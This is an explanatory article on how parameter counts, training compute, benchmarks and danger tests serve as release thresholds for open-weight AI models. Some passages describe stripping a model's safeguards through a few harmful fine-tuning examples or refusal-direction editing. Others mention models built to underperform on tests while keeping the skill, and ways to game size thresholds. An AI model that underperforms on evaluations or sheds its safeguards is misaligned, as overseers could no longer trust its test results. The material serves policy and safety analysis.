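# Compute, size, benchmark and danger-test thresholds for open-weight AI releases

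## What a threshold for open release has to do

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The developer usually decides whether a model is safe to publish, sometimes under a regulator's rules. Neither the developer nor the regulator can observe the harm a release will cause, so they set thresholds on things they can measure, such as the model's size, the computing power used to train it and its scores on tests.

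*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

### What the weights hand over

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model is shown data and these numbers are adjusted until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that spending for free, though running the largest models still takes powerful hardware. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on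 data they choose. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name than the common "open source".

With hosted access, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor and filter those requests, ban accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. It loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops some casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines. Release is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can easily remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,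 a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this training, and that a skilled team can then repost the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no current method that gives reliable assurance under these conditions. Licence terms do not make up for this, because developers have little power to enforce them.

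### Risk, proxies and thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Some industries set limits on it directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. AI has no comparable figures. It has little accident history, and a general-purpose model might contribute to harm in a huge number of ways, so risk estimates rely on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider these estimates still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

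Better data would only partly help, because much of the risk lies outside the model. Tse and colleagues divide the risk into four parts: the environment in which people deploy the model, the people or faults that might cause it to do harm, the model's capability, and society's ability to withstand the damage. Of these, only capability is a property of the model itself. A model that can help design a pathogen is less dangerous if DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, even though its weights and test scores are the same either way.

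Rules therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk. A threshold is the value of the proxy at which a restriction or an extra duty begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, describes it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The best-known values in AI are the 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute in the EU's AI Act and the 10^26 in a since-rescinded American executive order. Thresholds are also routine in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision, although a bank's riskiness barely changes as its assets grow from $249 billion to $251 billion. Because risk mostly varies by degrees, a threshold will always put some cases near the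 line on the wrong side.

### Two ways of being wrong

A threshold can allow the release of a dangerous model (a missed danger) or block the release of a harmless one (a needless restriction). Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

In an invented example, ten models await release, and each has a score from 0 to 100 on some proxy for danger. Three are dangerous, with scores of 55, 70 and 90. The seven harmless ones score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 75. A rule that restricts every model scoring 65 or above stops two of the dangerous models but misses the one at 55 and restricts the harmless one at 75. Lowering the threshold to 45 stops all three dangerous models but also restricts three harmless ones. Raising it to 80 allows the release of every harmless model, but also of two dangerous ones. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the harmless model at 75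 outscores two of the dangerous ones, and only a better proxy could fix that.

The best setting depends on how bad each error is. If a missed danger is more than twice as bad as a needless restriction, 45 is better than 65; if it is less bad than a needless restriction, 80 is the better choice. There is a clear argument for a lower threshold for open weights, because the developer can correct a needless restriction later by publishing the model but can never correct a missed danger. Tse and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

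This argument is limited because withholding a model also harms people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines who has to wait when a developer withholds a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Well-resourced attackers may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's outputs or obtain a foreign equivalent. Small defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, often can't do any of these. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For a group that would gain usefulness q from the model, a release adds q·e^(−λt), which is q multiplied by the chance that the group still lacks a substitute.

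In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 per cent. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more.

These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result also doesn't justify publishing everything. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, gain nearly the full benefit from a release, and the inability to recall a released model is a separate drawback. Across the range of inputs that Commey tried, each of four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, came out best somewhere. The model does show that a needless restriction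 causes some harm, and that the amount depends on who else can already get something similar.

### Five questions for any proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares candidate measures on six features. One, whether a measure rises with the developer's costs, is mainly about sparing small firms a regulatory burden. The other five also apply to the release decision: whether the measure tracks risk, is known before release, is cheap to measure, is verifiable by outsiders, and is hard to game.

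Tracking risk is the most important requirement and the hardest to satisfy. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so compute is a cruder proxy for risk than capability is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that a metric that works today may not work as well a year from now, and gives the example of compute used in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work after that phase, which a count of pre-training operations leaves out.

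Timing matters more for open-weight releases than for most regulation, because a threshold can't govern a release if it depends on information available only afterwards. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and can test the model once it exists, but can learn how many people use it, and for what, only after release. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to consider a model's reach, including whether it has 10,000 registered business users. That is a sensible test for a hosted service, whose provider can still add protections as the number grows. It can't be used to decide whether to allow an open release, because the weights are already out by the time anyone can count the users, and developers of open models may never get a good count.

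Some thresholds are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, and a developer can work out training compute from the model's specifications. Finding out what a model can do is much harder. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce large changes in the answer, and researchers still disagree about what an adequate evaluation looks like. The most serious problem for a release decision is that failing a test does not prove a model lacks the capability, because the testers may not have found the way to draw it out.

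The sources disagree about whether outsiders can more easily verify test results or training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that outsiders can reproduce a developer's test results, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier to verify, because a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing anything proprietary, while a test requires access to the model and expertise that regulators may lack. Each view holds for a different kind of outsider, since an evaluator who has the weights can rerun a test, but one who doesn't is better off asking the cloud provider about compute. Before an open release, only the developer has the weights, so outsiders can verify test results in advance only if the developer gives them access. Some form of check is worth requiring.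 The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York under which the regulated parties decided for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

Developers game a threshold when they deliberately lower the measurement without lowering the danger to match. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. They class better training methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is a fair description of motive, but such methods can still bring equally capable models under the threshold. Test scores are easier to game, because a developer can choose favourable tests or build a model that underperforms on them but keeps the underlying skill.

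### Triggers and bars

No available measure passes all five. Those that are easy to apply early track risk poorly, and those that track it better come later and take more work. Using different measures for different purposes partly solves this. Some thresholds only trigger further testing, while others block the release of any model above them unless something changes. Heim and Koessler recommend attaching mild, reversible consequences to crude proxies and reserving burdensome, definitive ones for better proxies. They would use compute as an initial filter and let capability tests determine what precautions a model needs. Koessler and colleagues add that risk estimates, though unreliable, should inform where the capability thresholds are set. American environmental regulators similarly first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carry out a full ecological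 risk assessment.

In the invented example, the line at 45 was a poor bar because it kept three harmless models from the public. It looks much better as a trigger for closer testing. Six models would be tested, and good tests would clear the three harmless ones. Their developers would lose some time and money but could still release them. The weakness of a trigger is that dangerous models can score below it. A dangerous model that scored 40 would never be tested, so even good tests would not catch it.

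Thresholds can allow partial release as well as full release or none. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted access, and a red zone where release stops. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and published the full weights once safety evaluations were complete. Staging allows time to find problems while the developer can still act on them, but the final release of the weights is as irreversible as any other open release.

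Five kinds of measure are in use or under discussion as triggers or bars. Four describe only the candidate model. The fifth compares its results with those of models that people can already obtain, to try to isolate the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, gave marginal risk more weight than the company had in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are out. DeepSeek built a release policy around such comparisons in December 2026, but the document disappeared from its website within a day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

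| Measure | What it observes | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The size of the model | At the design stage, before training |
| Training compute | The total number of operations in training | As an estimate before training, exactly once training ends |
| General benchmark scores | Broad ability in areas such as reasoning, science and coding | After training |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Ability to help with severe harm, such as biological or cyber attacks | After training, and only as far as testers can draw the ability out |
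| Comparison with existing models | The gap between the candidate and models already available | After training; the answer changes as other models appear |

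## Parameter count

Parameter count is the easiest of these measures to check on an open-weight model, because anyone can count the numbers in the published file. The leading closed developers keep the sizes of their hosted models secret, so outsiders have to infer them from prices, response speeds, or the number of obscure facts a model can recall. Li (2026) developed the fact-based method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, and its estimates can be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

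Size also determines what equipment someone needs to run an open-weight model, whereas the provider of a hosted model supplies the equipment. Governments have used size in their rules too. The rescinded American executive order referred to models with "tens of billions of parameters", and the EU's AI Act lists the number of parameters among its criteria.

### From parameters to hardware

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of its weights in fast memory. The space they take up is simple to work out:

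memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 35 GB. Running the model takes some additional memory for the text in progress. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB, so the 16-bit version needs at least two and the 4-bit version fits easily on one.

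Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, and a 4-bit format only 16. The rounding usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, especially if the developer prepares the model for it during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that most of their weights use a 4-bit format.

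Quantization doesn't change the parameter count. A threshold of 70 billion parameters treats the 140 GB and 35 GB versions of a model identically, although far more people can run the smaller one. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI wanted to fine-tune Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total. The weights alone would have taken 810 GB at 16 bits, so they used an 8-bit version, which takes about 405 GB.

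### Total and active parameters

A conventional, or dense, model uses practically every parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the largest open models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Much of each layer is divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has both a total parameter count and an active count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

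The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, which has about 13 billion active parameters but needs memory for all 47 billion.

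The ratio of total to active parameters has grown. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 total parameters for each active one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, has 33. Mistral Large 4 also has 49 billion active parameters but only one trillion in total, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 60 per cent larger by total count.

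Whether a rule counts total or active parameters can reverse a release decision. The table applies two hypothetical rules. One restricts models with more than 100 billion total parameters, and the other restricts models with more than 40 billion active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Restricted by the total rule? | Restricted by the active rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
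| Llama 3.3 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 70 billion | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Yes | Yes |

The rules give different results for three of the five models. The active-parameter rule would block the release of Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, but allow the release of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

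A rule that just says "parameters" lets developers choose which count to use, and even "total" and "active" need definitions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a later model, gives 552 billion parameters for the main network and another 196 billion for a set of lookup tables called Engram, so the total is 552 or 748 billion depending on whether the tables are included. The active count is 8 billion while the model processes a prompt and 16 billion while it writes the answer. Smaller discrepancies come from the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual count leaves it out. For the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), leaving it out lowers the active count from 3.75 billion to 3.31 billion.

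Total parameter count is a better basis than active count for decisions about open release, because it sets the memory requirement and seems to track ability more closely, though neither study cited here measured dangerous ability. In Li's tests of factual recall, the total count explained 67 per cent of the variation among mixture-of-experts models and the active count 41 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the error rate of simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The error was 0.044 for a Qwen model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The trend for dense models of the same family predicts 0.028 at the total size and 0.089 at the active size, so on this measure the model performed like a dense model with somewhat fewer than 35 billion parameters.

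Developers often compare models by active parameter count, as *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does for a model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters. This makes sense for comparing running costs, but a release threshold based on active count would be easy to evade, because a developer can add experts without activating more of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) lists small experimental models that all have about 82 million active parameters, while their totals range from 82 million to 765 million.

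### Cutting parameters from a finished model

Pruning lowers the parameter count by deleting weights that contribute little to a model's output, or whole experts that the router seldom selects. Trained networks tend to contain a lot of redundancy, so light pruning often does little damage, and further training can repair some of it.

The Indic-language model above shows how much a developer could change a model's parameter counts. It has 31.75 billion parameters in total, and each of its 23 expert layers contains 128 experts of about 10 million parameters, from which the router picks six per token. If the developer deleted half of those experts, the total would fall to about 17.1 billion, well below a 30-billion threshold. If the router instead picked three experts per token, the total would stay the same and the active count would fall from 3.31 billion to about 2.63 billion. *Training-Free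 Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) is about making that second kind of cut without retraining. Testing would have to show how much ability this particular model would lose from either change, but it would not necessarily lose half.

A model's parameter count also depends on whether zeroed weights are included. Some pruning methods set individual weights to zero but leave them in the file. A rule that counts every stored number would then show no change, while one that counts only non-zero weights might show the count falling by half.

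### Ability per parameter

Among similar models of the same age, size is a decent guide to ability. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, found that larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family and release window. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters beat the 7-billion version, and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion beat its 7-billion version. The pattern did not hold across generations, as the 7-billion Qwen 2.5 beat both the 13-billion Llama 2 and Mixtral.

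Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured this shift on a much larger set of models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, took the results of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, in areas such as instruction following, mathematics and graduate-level science. The leaderboard didn't record when developers had made the models, so Puri dated each one by the first upload of its configuration file. For a series of dates, Puri then took all the models that had passed a given average score and found the size at the 25th percentile, meaning that a quarter of them were that small or smaller. The size needed for an average of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. In the summary, Puri gives the fall for competitive scores as more than tenfold.

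To keep covering models at that score, a 70-billion-parameter threshold would have to drop to 7 billion after one year and 700 million after two. By then it would also restrict many old models that nobody considers dangerous.

The tenfold figure has several limitations. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests, which would make small models look more capable than they are. A score of 35 per cent was also well below the leaderboard's best, 52 per cent. The 25th percentile depends on which models people upload. Once one small model passes a score, many fine-tuned copies of it can lower the percentile further without any new progress. The data probably stop around May 2025, when Puri last consulted many of the cited web pages.

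A group at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" for capability density, which is roughly the ability a model delivers per parameter. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted the law to 29 open base models (models before any training as assistants) and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li cites 3.5 months. Over a year, these rates compound to between 11 and 12 times, close to Puri's result. The group's findings and Puri's aren't fully independent, since both rely on standard benchmarks and open models.

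Li argues that the densing law holds for only some of a model's abilities. Better training can fit skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters, but arbitrary facts are hard to compress. A model can't derive the year an institution was founded, so it has to store it, which takes about nine bits even if the date is known to fall within the past five centuries. Earlier experiments put a model's capacity at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to compare 100 open models with known release dates. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

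DeepSeek's own results are partly consistent with Li. The smaller V4-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on knowledge tests but comes close on reasoning when it reasons for longer. V4.1-Flash is harder to reconcile with Li. DeepSeek reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's on world knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters, excluding the Engram tables. Including those tables, V4.1-Flash has nearly half as many parameters as V4-Pro, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

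A small model that reasons well and has access to documents may be more dangerous than its size suggests, because it can look up facts it hasn't stored. Tse and colleagues point out that even if a developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, the model can still use such material when a search tool or a user supplies it.

Part of the gain per parameter comes from training small models for longer. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens and the much larger V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined the best scores attainable for a given amount of pre-training compute, using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, and only in mathematics did the limit keep rising. If scores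 for a given size have risen much faster than scores for a given amount of compute, then developers have been putting more computation into each parameter, and a parameter count can't register that. (Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, has also helped.)

A model's ability can change even when its size doesn't. Mistral's Large 4 had a trillion parameters both when Mistral previewed it in early October 2026 and when it published the weights later that month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three weeks of extra training in between raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

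### More capable, but harder to run

Larger models tend to be more capable, so each person who misuses one can do more with it, but fewer people have the equipment to run one. Even with every weight stored at 4 bits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up 800 GB, more than FAR.AI's eight-chip server could hold. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

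Tse and colleagues conclude that the largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. This barrier is lower than the memory figures suggest, because people can rent suitable machines by the hour, and a team that has altered a model can run it as a service for users who have no special hardware.

Small models are already enough for some harms. Puri simulated several kinds of misuse, including email fraud against a company's staff, a network of fake social-media accounts, voice-cloning scams and sexual extortion with fabricated images, and based the scale of each on real events. The social-media campaign, for example, copied one around the Brexit referendum in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. Puri broke each campaign down into the text, images and audio it would require, measured the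 computation for each on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and varied the assumptions over many runs. To allow for what the simulation left out, Puri widened the ranges by a factor of ten in each direction. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computation than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns.

These simulations show that the computing is affordable, but not that the campaigns would succeed. They assumed language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved such models good enough. The fraud scenario also assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. The evidence on persuasion is better. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. To prevent this sort of misuse,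 a size threshold would have to be set at a few billion parameters, which would restrict a huge number of harmless models. Size thresholds make more sense for rarer and more severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, where a few capable users could be enough and the model's ability matters more than the number of people who can run it.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI studied how the abilities of models without safeguards vary with size. They used Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. One way they removed the safeguards was by fine-tuning, in one version with just 51 harmful examples. Their other method, which requires no training, was to edit out the internal signal associated with refusing, but they couldn't apply it to the 405-billion model. Tse and colleagues cite this work when they advise developers to consider, before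 choosing a model's size, what it could do without its safeguards.

They then estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers: its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model's score and the original's.

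On the biology questions, accuracy rose from around 55 per cent for the smallest Llama to around 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. However, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95 per cent of the time, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give about 0.52 and 0.81, whereas most originals stayed below 0.05 at every size. The gap between models with and without safeguards therefore widens with scale, because larger models have more knowledge for the safeguards to hold back. Tests of the safeguarded versions would hardly reveal this.

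The finding covers only two model families, both with fairly basic safeguards. The product is also a rough stand-in for real danger, because the knowledge questions are harmless. The researchers note that a model that does worse on dangerous questions would get too high a score. Still, the direction of the finding is plausible, and it supports paying more attention to larger models of the same generation.

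Parameter count is of little help in deciding where to set a threshold. Among the Llama models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as size increased 405-fold, or roughly 3.5 points per doubling. A model just above 100 billion parameters would score almost the same as one just below. If the densing law is right, three or four months of progress raise scores on general benchmarks as much as doubling a model's size does.

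## Training compute

Training compute rises with both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, so it can differ greatly between two models with the same parameter count. Regulators have relied on it heavily, most visibly in the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nobody can determine it from the published weights, so it has to be estimated.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

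C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller costs.

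Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama therefore took more than 11 times as much compute, although V3 has more parameters in total. The active parameter count is the right one for estimating compute, because an expert that the router skips does no arithmetic for that token, but it is a poor basis for a size threshold. Putting V3's 671 billion total parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

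The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that they reach in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number and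 type of chips and the 67 days, but not the utilisation, could only place the total between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25. Chips also run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

The hardware count includes everything that ran on the machines, whether or not it belongs in the total. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, Erben and colleagues report that the two differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If V4-Pro's hardware count were 1.4 times its 6ND figure, the mean would be 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A gap of this size matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it can determine whether a model this close to a threshold exceeds it.

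Outsiders can check the parameter count, N, once the weights are released, but they have only the developer's figure for the number of training tokens, D. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

### From operations to harm

The argument for treating compute as a proxy for risk begins with scaling laws. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version in 2022:

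L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset get bigger. The formula gives a loss of about 1.82 for Llama 3.1 405B's size and data, and about 1.87 for a tenth of the compute, with N and D each 3.16 times smaller. The constants depend on the text used, so neither number is Llama's real loss. The curve is smooth, with no jump at 10^25 or any other value to mark the point where models become dangerous.

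Loss predicts ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which models got worse with scale, at least for a while, and others on which ability seemed to jump. Some of the jumps may come from how the tests are scored, since a test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for a closer one. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks. They consider that enough to forecast benchmark results, but they describe compute as an unreliable guide to any single task. This is a problem for release decisions, because the abilities that matter most are specific ones, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

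Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a particular ability with very little compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues cite work that raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent with extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has tested how accurately training compute can be estimated from benchmark scores. It held back some models whose compute was known, fitted curves to the rest, and compared its estimates with the true values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute. The conditions were fairly favourable, since Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient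 as the Llama 3 family and didn't apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering. An error of 2.2 times is small enough to sort models into rough classes, but too large to rank models with similar compute.

Zhang and colleagues found more recently that the best attainable scores for a given amount of pre-training compute have mostly held steady. Many models score below that maximum, so compute seems to be a more reliable guide to the highest score a model could reach than to the score a particular model will get.

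The last link, from ability to harm, depends on attackers and defences that no measurement of the model can capture.

### The case for a filter and the case against

Heim and Koessler accept nearly all of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still consider it the best first filter, because risk estimates and capability tests come too late and cost too much to run on every model. The measure also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At the rental prices they assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

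They would use the filter to give regulators a view of the most advanced models and to make companies study the risks properly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, points out that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

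Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker writes that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, argues that better data, better architectures and improvements after pre-training all make models more capable without a matching rise in compute, and that risk depends heavily on the training data and on where people deploy the model.

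One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed. Llama 3 8B also used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 implied by Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens. Cohere's complaint that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds was weaker. It was true of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Inflection AI had already reported reaching the EU's threshold with Inflection-2. Cohere also had an interest in the outcome, because such rules might cover it as a developer.

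A newer objection concerns inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could become as capable as those above it if users let it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. The gains have limits, and a model as old as GPT-4 might get little from 100,000 times the usual inference compute. Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each person used the model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't cap users' inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute rules place no duties on inference, though it still considers training compute useful for picking out models early.

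The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's evidence is a strong reason not to use compute to decide what happens to a model. It counts against using compute as a filter only to the extent that dangerous models fall below the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a compute threshold that triggers registration leads at worst to some unnecessary paperwork, whereas rules that prevent deployment require carefully weighing drawbacks and benefits.

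### When the filter misses an open model

The usual reply to Hooker is that regulators should use compute to choose which models to test, and use the test results to decide what happens to them. This is a good answer for hosted models, because a regulator can still order tests of a model that falls below the compute threshold. The EU's rules let the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

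For open weights, the reply holds only above the compute threshold. Below it, compute does determine the outcome, because a developer can release a model that nobody was required to test. The Commission could still impose duties on the developer afterwards, but it couldn't get the weights back.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would often exempt models stronger than the ones it sends for testing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is well above that threshold and would have been tested, while several stronger models would have been exempt. DeepSeek-V3 is well below the threshold, yet it outperformed Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own evaluations. DeepSeek built R1, its first widely used reasoning model, by training V3 further, and R1 also stayed below the threshold. V4-Pro is below it on a plain 6ND count. Such cases become more common every year as compute needs fall.

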